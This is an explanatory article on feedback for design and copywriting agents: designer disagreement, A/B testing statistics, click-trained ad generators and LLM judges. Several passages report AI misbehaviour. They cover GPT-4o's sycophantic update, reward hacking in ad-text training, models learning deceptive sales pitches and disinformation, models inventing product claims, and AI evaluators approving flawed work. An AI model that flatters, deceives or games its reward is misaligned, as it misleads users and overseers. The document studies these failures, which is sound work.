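Voters disagree partly because some of their choices are careless or nearly random, and a larger sample averages that out. They also disagree because they want different things, and collecting more votes measures that disagreement more precisely but doesn't remove it.

Professional designers also often disagree. Peng and colleagues had 20 designers judge the same 600 pairs of mobile screens generated by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, two designers picked the same screen 62.4% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.25. If the designers had split 75 to 25 on every pair, their rate of agreement would have been about the same.

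Agreement was 72% for forms, where the layout is structured and the main action is clear, but only 54–57% for login screens, media players, camera screens and pages of terms. So the owner can probably expect more agreement about her checkout form than about the look of her landing page.

Thirteen of the designers came back to explain their choices on 106 pairs that had divided the group almost evenly. GPT-5 sorted their reasons into themes. Some designers wanted a calm screen with few options, while others wanted more information in one view. They also disagreed about light or dark colours, decorative pictures, and whether one prominent button was better than a fuller set of controls. These reasons are more useful to an agent than a 10 to 10 vote because each suggests a distinct version to try.

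The researchers also tested whether the designers had consistent personal tastes. They trained a separate scoring model on part of each designer's votes, and it predicted 60.2% of that designer's choices on pairs it hadn't seen. A model trained on all 20 designers' votes predicted 57.5%, despite having twenty times as much data. The designers therefore do seem to have some consistent personal tastes, though neither result was far above the 50% expected from guessing. Each designer judged each pair only once, and the researchers noticed that some changed their minds while deciding, so the study can't show how much of the disagreement was taste and how much was indecision.

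Raw agreement looks lower when voters have more options. *Beauty in the Eye of AI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied drawings of networks, in which lines join dots. For each of 11,531 networks, participants chose their favourite of eight layouts. Two people picked the same layout 38.34% of the time, compared with 12.5% expected by chance. Agreement rose to 50.67% when the researchers counted near-identical layouts as the same. All the voters agreed on only 5.15% of the networks.

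Much of this agreement probably reflects a general preference for certain styles. Two of the eight layout methods received 43.4% and 34.8% of all the votes. If people had chosen among the methods in those proportions, without looking at the particular drawing, they would still have agreed about a third of the time. A design agent could learn a house style from results like these, but it would learn less about which layout suits a given page. How often people agree with each other also limits how closely an LLM judge can match them.

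### The split audience

Averaging can hide a disagreement completely. Suppose 60% of the shop's visitors choose page A nine times in ten, because they like its plain layout. The other 40% choose page B nine times in ten, because they like its large photographs. Page A's share of the vote is

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58

Each group in this audience favours its own page by 382 Elo points. A's overall 58% share converts to a lead of only 56 points, which looks like a mild preference for A that nobody in the audience has.

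If 60% of visitors find page A slightly nicer than page B and 40% find A unreadable, A wins the vote, but B might well be the better page to publish. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to this pair doesn't help because, as *Differential Voting* (2026) notes, the fit recovers which version the majority prefers. With several versions and mixed tastes, the result is closer to a Borda count, which ranks each version by how often it beats the others. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) points out that this ranking can differ from a ranking by average benefit, even with unlimited votes. The paper proposes modelling each choice together with the time it took, since people tend to decide faster when their preference is strong.

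If each person votes once, no number of votes on this pair will reveal the split, because an audience in which everyone leans 58% towards A would produce the same results. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) treats this as a limit of the feedback itself that holds however the votes are combined. A second vote from each person separates the two cases. A person's two votes would match 51% of the time in the mildly inclined audience (0.58² + 0.42²), compared with 82% in the split audience (0.9² + 0.1²). About twenty people voting twice would usually be enough to tell which audience the shop has. The second vote should use a different pair with the same contrast between plain layout and large photographs, so that people don't repeat a remembered answer.

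An owner who finds a split can ask the agent for two pages if she can tell which group each visitor belongs to. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) tested this idea with votes simulated from coffee ratings. It measured how badly each method served the worst-off group, on a scale where 1 is ideal. Learning each group's preferences separately gave 1.09, compared with 1.23 for pooling everyone. Smaller groups are the easiest to miss, and *Uncovering latent consensus in heterogeneous populations* (2026) gives an example in which one table of combined preferences hides two groups, of 90% and 10%, that no single ranking can represent.

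### Whose votes should count

Votes on the shop's page could come from the general public, designers, the owner as client, or people who buy handmade mugs. Each group would be answering a different question. On matters of private taste, the owner's vote decides, even if another page is more popular.

Experts are most useful for spotting faults that other people feel but can't name, such as weak hierarchy or uneven spacing. They may also give steadier rankings. Huang and colleagues found that MT-bench, which used expert annotators, was the only robust set of chatbot comparisons they tested. They had to remove 92 of its 3,355 human votes to change the winner. Its questions were also more carefully designed than those on public sites, which may partly explain the result. Expert approval is a weaker guide to what customers like. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that expert taste correlates only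 moderately with that of ordinary users, who may care more about novelty or a familiar brand than about fine typography.

A public crowd is quick to reach, but few of its members may want the product, such as a mug. DesignArena partly avoids this problem because the person who votes also wrote the request and knows what it was for. Open voting also needs protection from herding. Jung and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment in which one early up-vote raised a post's final score by about 25%, and their own experts voted blind.

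The intended audience should have the most say in whether the page is clear and appealing, because the page is for them. So the owner might have designers reject pages with obvious faults, then remove any she dislikes and let likely buyers choose among the rest. Pooling all the votes would let the largest group decide questions it knows little about.

### Asking designers for more than a vote

A vote tells the agent which page won, but not what to change. Wu, Swearngin and colleagues (2025), in *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback*, tested whether designers could teach a model more by working in their usual ways. The researchers, at Apple, recruited 21 professional designers to review web pages that the open model Qwen2.5-Coder had written. Each designer spent 10.5 minutes on each of four tasks:

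- ranking, or choosing the better of two pages;
- commenting on one page in writing;
- sketching, or marking areas of the page and attaching a comment to each;
- revising the page directly in design software.

This produced 1,460 annotations, all of which the researchers turned into preference pairs. For comments and sketches, a language model rewrote the page to follow the designer's advice, and the new page counted as the preferred one. For revisions, the preferred page was the one the designer had edited. Six members of the research team then looked at a sample of the pairs and picked the better design in each, without knowing which was supposed to be better.

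| Feedback | Annotations | Researchers agreed with the designer's side | Model trained on it, compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 1,063 | 49.2% | Slightly worse, and the lowest rated of all |
| Comments | 152 | 57.3% | Little change or slightly worse |
| Sketches | 181 | 63.6% | Best of all |
| Revisions | 64 | 76.1% | Better |

The designers made 4.8 rankings a minute, but each revision took 3.45 minutes, about as long as 17 rankings. Yet the 64 revisions improved the model and the 1,063 rankings didn't. Sketches did best. Wu and colleagues suggest this was because there were nearly three times as many sketches as revisions, which made up for the sketches' lower quality. Sketches also gave the language model more specific instructions than comments did. A designer who had marked an area might write "make this text larger", whereas one who only commented was more likely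 to write that the page had poor information hierarchy.

The agreement rates somewhat exaggerate the weakness of ranking. The researchers had already removed the worst pages, so designers often had to choose between two similar pages with different flaws. Revision pairs are easier to judge because they compare a flawed page with a professional's repair of it. The low agreement on rankings may therefore be due to hard pairs rather than careless designers. Ranking is still weak training data in this setting, because an agent in a loop also produces many similar pages.

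The evidence about the trained models is more limited. The same six researchers judged them in 405 blind comparisons, or about 27 for each pair of models. 27 votes alone are enough to reliably detect only a preference of about 76% or more, though the ratings also draw on each model's results against the others. In a second test, the researchers used the reward model trained on sketches to improve a newer open model, Qwen3-Coder. Its pages then rated higher than those of GPT-5, one of the strongest models at the time. The 181 sketches did not come from pages Qwen3-Coder wrote, so the designers' advice carried over to another model, though one from the same family.

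The shop's owner could use the same approach within a single run. Ten minutes of circling the parts of the page that bother her, with a few words on each, would probably help the agent more than ten minutes of choosing between versions. She could vote only at the end, when she has two or three finished pages to choose from.

### When quick approval misleads

The easiest human vote to collect is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, days after releasing it. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI called this behaviour sycophantic.

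OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model update that added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and their relative weights shape the models' behaviour. The company believed that the update's changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also said that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

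OpenAI used human judgement again before the release, and its two groups of judges disagreed. The small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they hadn't specifically identified sycophancy. The company had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and its other evaluations looked good. It sided with the users and released the update on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday 27 April it could see the problem, and the next day it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

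This is OpenAI's own early account, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs data. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher information, and each change had looked beneficial separately. But the account fits how the signal works, since users rate an answer moments after reading it, when praise is pleasant and the results of bad advice are still to come. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In the later account, OpenAI also promised to block a release over qualitative concerns, even when user trials look good.

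The users who liked the new version in the trial were reporting a real preference, so more votes of the same kind would only have confirmed the result. The shop's owner could make a similar mistake if she approves each revision just after reading the agent's upbeat summary, because her approval would reward the summary as well as the page. She can reduce that risk by comparing unlabelled screenshots of the old and new pages before she reads the summary, and looking at them again the next day.

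## Clicks and sales as a signal

Voters can like a page they would never buy from. Clicks and purchases avoid this problem because they record what people did with their own time and money. But purchases are rare, so a shop owner needs many visitors to tell whether a page is better or sold more by chance.

### The randomised test

In an A/B test, a program randomly assigns each visitor to the old page (A) or the new page (B), shows returning visitors the same page as before, and counts the purchases in each group. Random assignment spreads gift buyers, bargain hunters and people who arrived by accident about evenly between the groups, and both groups visit during the same weeks. If a shop owner instead replaced the page on 1 December and compared December's sales with November's, most of the difference would come from Christmas shopping.

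The test can use the same standards as a vote, 5% significance and 80% power. The number of visitors each version needs is then approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)) / (p_B − p_A)²

where p_A and p_B are the two conversion rates. For a rise from 2.0% to 2.2%, this gives 7.84 × 0.04112 / 0.002², or about 80,600 visitors per version. The last column below assumes that the shop has 1,000 visitors a day.

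| Rise in conversion rate | Visitors per version | Length of the test |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% to 2.1% | 315,000 | 630 days |
| 2.0% to 2.2% | 80,600 | 161 days |
| 2.0% to 2.5% | 13,800 | 28 days |
| 2.0% to 3.0% | 3,800 | 8 days |

Because the formula squares the difference, a test needs roughly four times as many visitors to detect an improvement half as large. A rise from 2.0% to 2.2% means 10% more sales, which would be a good result for a single revision. The agent could write twenty versions in an afternoon, but testing them one after another for improvements of that size would take 3.2 million visitors, or nearly nine years at this shop.

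### False winners

Suppose that none of the twenty revisions makes any difference, and the owner keeps each one that passes a one-sided 5% test, which looks only for improvement. Each useless revision has a 95% chance of failing the test. The chance that all twenty fail is 0.95^20, or 36%, so there is a 64% chance of at least one false winner. (The equivalent figure for votes was 40% because that test was two-sided, and only half of its false alarms favour the new version.)

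False winners remain a problem even when some of the revisions work. If two of the twenty raise the conversion rate to 2.2% and the other eighteen do nothing, tests with 80% power will pass an average of 1.6 good revisions and 0.9 useless ones, so more than a third of the winners will be false. The owner can divide the 5% significance threshold by twenty to reduce false winners, but each version then needs about 137,000 visitors, compared with 64,000 for a single one-sided test.

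Small tests also exaggerate the gains they find. With 10,000 visitors per version, page B has to lead by about 0.33 percentage points to pass. If its true advantage is 0.2 points, it will pass about a quarter of the time, and when it does, the measured gain will be at least 60% too large. An agent that logs what worked in such tests would record inflated gains.

### Sending more visitors to the better page

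An even split sends half the visitors to the worse page until the test ends. If the new page converts at 1.8% instead of 2.0%, the shop loses about 160 sales by showing it to 80,600 people. A bandit method reduces this loss by shifting traffic towards versions that are doing well. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", where a gambler has to find the best machine while paying to play each one.

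Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, is one such method:

1. For each page, keep a beta distribution, a curve that gives the plausible conversion rates. Its two parameters are the number of purchases plus one and the number of visitors who didn't buy plus one.
2. When a visitor arrives, draw one conversion rate at random from each page's curve.
3. Show the visitor the page with the higher draw.
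4. Record whether the visitor buys, update that page's curve, and return to step 2.

Suppose page A has made 20 sales from 1,000 visitors and page B has made 26. The curves for their likely sales rates centre on about 2.1% and 2.7% but overlap a good deal. A random draw from B's curve will be higher than one from A's about 81% of the time, so B will get about that share of the next visitors. If B's lead was luck, its measured sales rate will tend to fall as more people see it, and A's share of visitors will rise again.

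A bandit can test eight headlines at once and quickly send fewer visitors to the bad ones. Purchases are still rare, though, so it still takes a very long time to tell two nearly equal pages apart. The losing page also gets few visitors, which leaves its conversion rate uncertain. A bandit therefore suits an owner who mainly wants sales during the test, while splitting visitors evenly is better for learning how much a particular change helped.

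Shifting traffic between pages during a test can also make one page look better than another that performs equally well. Suppose two identical pages, A and B, convert at 1% on weekdays and 3% at weekends. Each gets 500 visitors during the week, then B happens to get ahead and receives 900 of the 1,000 weekend visitors. A finishes with 8 sales from 600 visitors (1.3%) and B with 32 from 1,400 (2.3%). Comparing the pages within each day removes the error.

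### Early stopping and late purchases

If the owner checks a two-sided 5% test ten times at even intervals and stops as soon as one page is significantly ahead, the chance of finding a difference between two equally good pages rises from 5% to about 19%. An agent with access to the sales figures could check every hour, which would raise the chance further. The owner can prevent this by fixing the number of visitors in advance, or by setting a stricter threshold for each check, about 1% if there will be ten.

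People may also buy days after they visit. Suppose both pages eventually convert 2% of visitors, but B has a countdown timer that hurries people. Half of A's buyers and 80% of B's buy on the day they visit. Measured on that day alone, B converts 1.6% of visitors and A only 1.0%. To compare the pages fairly, the owner can give every visitor the same period to buy, say seven days, and leave out anyone whose seven days aren't over. A bandit needs the same rule, because otherwise it counts people who are still deciding as people who didn't buy.

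### When each version reaches a different audience

A website's owner can assign visitors at random, but an advertising platform chooses who sees each advertisement. When someone opens Facebook, Meta holds an auction among the advertisements aimed at that person. The result depends on the advertisers' bids and a prediction of how the person will respond. Meta's A/B tests randomly divide people into two groups, one that may see advertisement A and one that may see B, but the auction still decides who in each group sees the advertisement.

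Suppose younger people click on mug advertisements 4% of the time and older people 2%, whatever the wording. If 70% of text A's viewers are young and only 30% of text B's, A will have a click-through rate (CTR) of 3.4% and B 2.6%. A appears to be 31% better, although the two texts are equally good at getting clicks.

*Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) compares the audiences that saw each version of an ad in 181,890 A/B tests. The comparisons covered age, gender, location, activity and 72 numbers that Meta uses to summarise each user for advertising. In 22% of these comparisons, the audiences differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations, a common threshold for a meaningful difference.

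The researchers found almost no imbalance in 3,204 of Meta's Lift tests, with only 0.16% of comparisons crossing the threshold. A Lift test compares people who may see a campaign with people who can't. Both groups go through the same auction, but Meta withholds the advertisement from the second group just before it would appear. This design also lets advertisers estimate how many sales the campaign added. An A/B test has no group without advertisements, so the sales it counts can include purchases that people would have made anyway.

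Four of the five researchers work for Meta, one of them part-time. They argue that uneven delivery is intentional and useful, since an advertiser wants to know how each version will perform in normal use. This argument is fair if the owner only has to choose between two finished advertisements, but weaker if an agent will learn from the result. The agent might conclude that jokes sell mugs and put a joke on the landing page, when the joke only attracted a younger audience on Facebook.

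Giving both versions of an ad the same objective, targeting, budget, bidding and placement reduces the imbalance. Burtch and colleagues found no imbalance in tests with closely matched settings, but only three tests in their main sample met the strictest standard. They found 17 more by searching two years of records and ran one themselves. The results are encouraging, but 21 tests are too few to guarantee that matched settings always prevent imbalance.

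### Training on past clicks

An advertising platform has records of what millions of people clicked, while a small shop can't test thousands of headlines. Meta used such records to train AdLlama, a model that suggests advertising text. It first trained a reward model on pairs of advertisements that differed only in their text, then trained AdLlama to score well on that reward model, with penalties for length and for drifting from the starting model.

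The pairs came from a tool that lets advertisers enter several texts for the same advertisement. Jiang and colleagues kept English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters with at least 2,000 views, which gave about 7 million pairs. On pairs not used in training, the reward model picked the text with the higher CTR about 57% of the time. The researchers also tried a model that predicted each text's CTR directly, but it was worse at ranking similar texts.

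Suppose, for example, that each unit of drift lowers the score by 0.1 points and each token (a word or part of a word) lowers it by 0.005. A 40-token text with a reward of 1.2 and a drift of 3 has a final score of 1.2 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.7. A 90-token text with a reward of 1.3 and a drift of 4 gets 1.3 − 0.4 − 0.45 = 0.45. The longer text has the higher reward, but training will favour the shorter one.

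An accuracy of 57% can be useful even though it seems hardly better than guessing. One reason is that the clicks themselves are noisy. If two texts have true click-through rates of 3.0% and 3.2% and Facebook shows each of them 2,000 times, the better text will get more clicks only about 64% of the time, ignoring ties. Even a perfect predictor would appear to be wrong on more than a third of such pairs.

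The other reason is that a small advantage adds up over many choices. If the scores and the true CTRs both follow bell curves, 57% accuracy corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22. Keeping the highest-scoring of eight texts would then raise the expected CTR by 0.31 standard deviations, compared with 1.42 for a perfect predictor. If the standard deviation among texts is 10% of the average CTR, the weak predictor raises the expected CTR by about 3%.

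Training a generator on a predictor's scores works as long as the predictor's errors are mostly random. If the predictor consistently overrates text with a particular fault, the generator will learn to produce that fault. Jiang and colleagues found that the reward kept rising during training, but after a certain point the text became irrelevant or repetitive, a form of reward hacking. To choose which saved version of the model to use, they monitored scores from a second reward model, trained on different data, and collected a small number of human preferences.

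### What the AdLlama test measured

The live test ran from 16 February to 25 April 2024 and included 34,849 US advertisers. Meta randomly gave 17,217 of them AdLlama and the rest a model trained only to imitate a curated set of advertisements. Advertisers in both groups wrote their own text, saw the model's suggestions, and could use, edit or ignore them.

The click-through rate was 6.7% higher with AdLlama (p = 0.0296), at about 3.3% compared with 3.1%. The standard error gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7% to 13%, so AdLlama probably helped, but the size of the gain is quite uncertain. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more text variations (an average of 19.9, compared with 16.8), but no more advertisements.

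The extra variations may account for part of the higher CTR. Meta's delivery system favours the variations that perform best, so supplying more variations gives it more to choose from. The test measured the whole tool, including the advertisers' own selections, so it can't show how much of the gain came from better writing. The system may also have found a more responsive audience for AdLlama's text.

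The study measured clicks, views, advertisements and variations, and reports no sales. The researchers used clicks because purchases are sparse, and the sample-size formula shows how much this matters. If 3% of views lead to a click and 2% of clicks lead to a purchase, 0.06% of views end in a sale. Detecting a 10% rise in sales would then take about 50 times as many views as detecting a 10% rise in clicks.

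The researchers describe the higher CTR as a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment, but this assumes the additional clickers buy as often as the others. If the share of clickers who buy falls from 2% to 1.87%, a 6.7% rise in clicks adds no sales. An advertisement can easily cause such a fall by attracting curious people who don't want a mug.

### Live clicks and predicted purchases

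AdLlama learned from old advertisements that people had written. In *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company Alibaba instead trained a model on live tests of model-written product titles on the company's shopping platform. They paired each model-written title that won its test with the human-written title it beat. Their first model learned from 50,000 such pairs but won only 42.1% of its live comparisons with human-written titles.

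The researchers blamed noise. Most products had few views after two weeks, and a product with 100 views might get only three clicks. They trained separate models on products with different numbers of views and tested them all on the same set of reliable pairs. The model trained on products with up to 100 views was right 52.3% of the time, compared with 54.9% for 101–500 views and 57.6% for more than 500. Selecting only winning titles also fills the training data with titles that won by chance, just as the shop's owner collects false winners.

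To address this, the team ran the same test on a second group of users. A pair of titles got full weight in training if the same title won in both groups, and half weight otherwise. Pairs with a larger difference in click-through rate also got more weight. This is a fairly mild filter, because two equally good titles will finish in the same order in both groups about half the time. The team also produced more varied titles by having the model imitate a different successful example each time.

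The new system raised CTR by 1.11% and revenue per thousand views by 1.02% compared with human-written titles. Where advertisers pay for each click, a platform's revenue rises with clicks whether or not anyone buys, so even the revenue gain may not reflect more sales.

The search company Baidu optimised more directly for conversions, meaning purchases and similar actions. In *RELATE*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict conversions per view from the search query and the text of the advertisement. A language model then learned to write advertisements that scored well on this prediction and on measures of quality and variety. In a live test, conversions per view were 9.19% higher than with an older production system. A model that had only learned from successful advertisements achieved a 5.25% increase. If both figures use the same baseline, RELATE beat that model by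 about 3.7%. The paper reports that the gain was statistically significant but gives neither the size of the test nor a confidence interval.

RELATE, from Baidu, is the best evidence here that an agent's writing can increase conversions as well as clicks. Its 9.19% gain doesn't show that Baidu's method is better than Alibaba's, because Baidu compared its method with an older model, while Alibaba compared its own with human writers.

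### What a real gain can leave out

Even a real increase in sales can come from a page the owner wouldn't want. If the agent writes that the mugs are dishwasher-safe when they aren't, more people may buy them. The A/B test would correctly show a rise in sales, but sales figures don't show whether the claim was true.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether training a model to win over an audience also makes it less honest. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the source. The audience was another language model, GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 different characters. Each character read two messages and chose one, and the models learned from the messages the majority preferred.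 In some runs, the models also learned to predict the characters' comments.

To detect deception, GPT-4o compared each message with its source and answered a question about it. The sales question asked whether the pitch involved conduct that would probably count as unfair or deceptive in commerce, and the disinformation question asked whether the message contained numbers that were not in the source. Human annotators agreed with GPT-4o on 18 of 20 examples for four of the five questions, and on 16 of 20 for the question about encouraging unsafe behaviour.

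| Task | Reported gain | Reported harm | Share of messages with the harm, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% | 14.0% more deceptive marketing | 2.28% to 2.60% |
| Elections | 4.9% | 22.3% more disinformation | 5.70% to 6.97% |
| | | 12.5% more populist rhetoric | 26.69% to 30.01% |
| Social media | 7.5% | 188.6% more disinformation | 1.66% to 4.79% |
| | | 16.3% more encouragement of unsafe behaviour | 1.60% to 1.86% |

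The gains are percentage points above an even split. A gain of 6.3% in "sales" means that simulated shoppers chose the trained model's pitch 56.3% of the time. The sales and election rows combine results from different training runs. In sales, the Llama run that gained 6.3 points had only a 5.7% increase in deceptive marketing. The 14.0% increase comes from another Llama run, which gained 5.9 points. The election row combines a gain from Llama with harms from Qwen. The social media figures come from a single Qwen run.

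The evidence on deceptive sales pitches is weak. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, and in two of them it flagged 2.54% of pitches both before and after the training that produced the 14.0% figure, so the whole increase came from the other check. Qwen's social media result is much stronger, since disinformation nearly tripled and the three checks closely agreed. But Llama's disinformation on social media fell by 28.9% in the equivalent run. Across all tasks, models and training methods, the harms rose in 18 of 20 comparisons. When El and Zou described the audience only by age, sex, education, location and income, populism and sales deception still rose on average, but election disinformation didn't change and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

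Human readers confirmed part of the result, preferring the trained model's pitch to the original Llama model's in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. They were answering a survey, not spending money, and the survey didn't test whether false claims caused the preference. False claims might make a pitch more appealing. For example, the original model's pitch for a watch case didn't mention its material, while a trained model praised its "soft and flexible silicone", which appeared nowhere in the product description. A simulated shopper can't discover this, but El and Zou acknowledge that real customers might punish false claims.

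*Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan et al., 2024) discusses an agent that revises its social media posts to increase engagement and makes them more toxic in the process. This can happen within a single run, without further training.

These harms can occur even when the score is accurate. A larger test or an independent judge can reveal a wrong score, such as when a useless headline wins by luck or AdLlama's reward rises while its text gets worse. But if a false claim sells more mugs, a larger test will only confirm the increase, so the owner also has to measure other things, such as refunds, complaints or the accuracy of the copy.

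### Imposing truthfulness as a constraint

Sales needn't measure honesty, because the owner can require the copy to be true and let the agent maximise sales within that limit. How well this works depends on how she enforces the requirement.

Telling agents to be honest is the weakest method, and El and Zou's models already had such an instruction. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six wordings in a simulated market where language models wrote product listings. The agents saw some of a product's true features and their rivals' listings, and could add further claims. When the researchers told them to win at all costs, 43–93% of the added claims were false with an honesty instruction, compared with 82–99% without one. A warning that lying would damage the seller's reputation worked best, but only for GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose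 false-claim rates fell to 48% and 43%. All four models in the study are now old, and newer ones may follow such instructions better.

A developer can instead reward honesty in training, but *RELATE* shows a possible downside. Wang and colleagues added one reward at a time and recorded the results at the same point in training each time. In the table, semantic quality covers factual correctness, relevance and compliance with advertising rules.

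| Rewards | Predicted conversions per view | Semantic quality |
|---|---|---|
| Length and format | 0.128% | 0.881 |
| The above, plus conversions | 0.450% | 0.658 |
| The above, plus variety | 0.320% | 0.621 |
| The above, plus semantic quality | 0.184% | 0.935 |

Rewarding conversions alone made the text less accurate, relevant or compliant. Adding the quality reward raised quality above its earlier level but removed about 70% of the remaining gain in predicted conversions. Some of that gain may not have been real, because the conversion model could have overestimated how well exaggerated text would convert. The full system, which includes the quality reward, still increased live conversions.

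The training method may also affect how often a model lies. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model towards honest outcomes made it lie less often, while another form of training changed the rate by only about two percentage points.

A reward for honesty also doesn't set a strict limit, because a large enough gain in conversions can outweigh a false claim when both count towards the same score. Wang and colleagues began with minimum standards for quality and variety, but then combined everything into one score. Baidu's compliance system still rejected about 6% of RELATE's advertisements, down from 17% for the previous model. A strict limit needs a separate check that rejects any page with a false claim, however well the page sells.

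Yang, Wang and colleagues considered a marketplace that can't make this check because it doesn't know the facts about each product. It sees only complaints, some of them mistaken. Their penalty reduces a seller's reputation, and therefore its sales, by

c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

where D is the complaint rate, τ is slightly above the rate that an honest seller would get by mistake, r is the seller's reputation from 0 to 1, and c sets the overall strength. With τ = 0.075, a seller with complaints from 7% of buyers loses nothing. The researchers set λ at about 3.6, so a seller with a perfect reputation loses 4.6 times as much as one with none for the same excess complaints. They assumed that buyers check trusted sellers less carefully, so each complaint about such a seller represents more deception.

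This let honest sellers keep all their sales, compared with 91% under a strong flat penalty. But the penalty alone barely changed what the agents wrote. They became more honest only when they also received a note, after their score fell, telling them to reconsider what might have caused the drop. With a reminder that stayed in place for the rest of the run, the share of false claims fell by 17 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model. The shop's owner could similarly add refunds and complaints to the sales figures she gives her agent, and ask it to find the claims that caused them.

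She also has an advantage over the marketplace because she knows her mugs. She can write down their size, material, care instructions and delivery times, and reject any page with a factual claim that isn't on the list. This would catch "dishwasher-safe", but not a photograph that makes a small mug look large or a vague promise such as "high-quality materials", which El and Zou's trained model also added to the watch case. Someone has to check for those by looking at the page and judging what a customer would believe.

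## How a language model is made to judge design and writing

A language model can look at every draft the shop owner's agent produces, which the owner can't do herself. It can compare the copy with her list of facts and check for photographs that make a small mug seem large. How much this helps depends partly on how well the model judges and partly on the form of its verdict, because the generator can only use what the verdict contains.

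### Four forms of verdict

An LLM judge can return one score, a choice between two versions, a checklist of yes-or-no answers, or a written critique. These are examples for the mug shop's page:

| Form | Example | What the generator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| One score | 68 out of 100 | Keep the page if earlier versions scored lower, then guess what to change |
| Choice between two | The new page is better | Keep the new page, without knowing why it won or whether either page is good |
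| Checklist | Price visible without scrolling: no | Fix the items that failed, but learn nothing about faults the list leaves out |
| Written critique | The photograph is so dark that the brown glaze looks black | Make that change, which helps if the critic is right |

Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* uses the example of a cake judge to show the weakness of a single score. The judge likes the ganache and the shavings on top and wants far more cherries, but writes down only "4/5". The baker learns that this cake did better than one that got 3, but not that it needs more cherries.

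A choice between two versions contains even less information, but the judge doesn't have to decide what 68 out of 100 means. A model may also favour whichever version it sees first. *Feedback Descent* (Lee, Boen and Finn, 2025) therefore had its judge compare each pair of pictures twice, once in each order, and counted a win only if both answers agreed. If they differed, the judge tried again, up to three times, and the comparison was discarded if the answers still disagreed.

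### Turning a checklist into a score

A checklist can also produce a score, which the loop needs if it has to rank many versions. The usual formula is

score = (total weight of the items passed) / (total weight of all items)

The page passes an item that describes a merit if it has the merit, and passes an item that describes a fault if it doesn't have the fault. Suppose the owner's rubric has four items:

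- The headline makes clear what the shop sells (weight 3).
- The price is visible without scrolling (weight 2).
- The photograph shows a mug in use (weight 1).
- Fault: text overlaps the photograph (weight 2).

A draft has the right headline and photograph and no overlapping text, but its price is too far down the page. Its score is (3 + 0 + 1 + 2) / (3 + 2 + 1 + 2) = 6/8 = 0.75.

Suppose the agent now moves the price up and accidentally prints it over the photograph. The page gains two points and loses two, so it still scores 0.75. The agent can't detect either effect from the score alone, so it needs the four answers to identify what to fix.

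A blank page would score 2/8 = 0.25, because it has no overlapping text. The owner can prevent this by making some items compulsory, so that a page without a clear headline scores zero. She also has to choose the items and their weights, which is a judgement about what makes a good page.

### Anthropic's design experiment

The web-design loop that Anthropic described in March 2026 combined scores with written critiques. Its engineer took the idea from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and a second tries to tell them from real ones. On its own, Claude tended to produce safe, predictable layouts and then praise them confidently, even when a person could see that they were mediocre, so the engineer had a separate agent judge the designs.

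The engineer thought that a model can't answer "Is this design beautiful?" consistently, but can check a page against stated principles. The four criteria were:

- Design quality: whether the colours, type, layout and images form a coherent whole with a mood of its own.
- Originality: whether someone seems to have made deliberate choices, instead of relying on templates, stock components and habits typical of AI, such as purple gradients over white cards.
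- Craft: whether the type hierarchy, spacing, colour harmony and contrast are technically sound.
- Functionality: whether users can understand the page, find the main actions and complete their tasks without guessing.

The engineer gave more weight to design quality and originality because Claude already did well on the other two criteria. The engineer also gave the evaluator sample designs with detailed score breakdowns, which brought its judgements closer to the engineer's taste and made its scores drift less from round to round. The mug shop's owner could calibrate a judge the same way, by giving it a few pages she loves and a few she can't stand, each with scores and reasons.

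The loop ran for 5 to 15 rounds, each of them slow because the evaluator operated the live page in a browser. In any round, the generator could start afresh instead of refining its design. In one run, it was building a website for a Dutch art museum and by the ninth round had a polished, dark landing page, much as the engineer expected. In the tenth, it discarded that page and built a three-dimensional room with paintings on the walls and doorways leading to other galleries. A loop that could only make small improvements to its best version would probably not have produced this design.

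The separate evaluator was also lenient towards work by a language model, but making it sceptical was far easier than making the generator critical of its own work. The engineer later used the same arrangement for software and found that the evaluator would identify a real fault, then conclude that it didn't matter and approve the work. The engineer corrected this by reading the evaluator's logs for verdicts that seemed wrong and rewriting its instructions. It took several rounds before the grading seemed reasonable.

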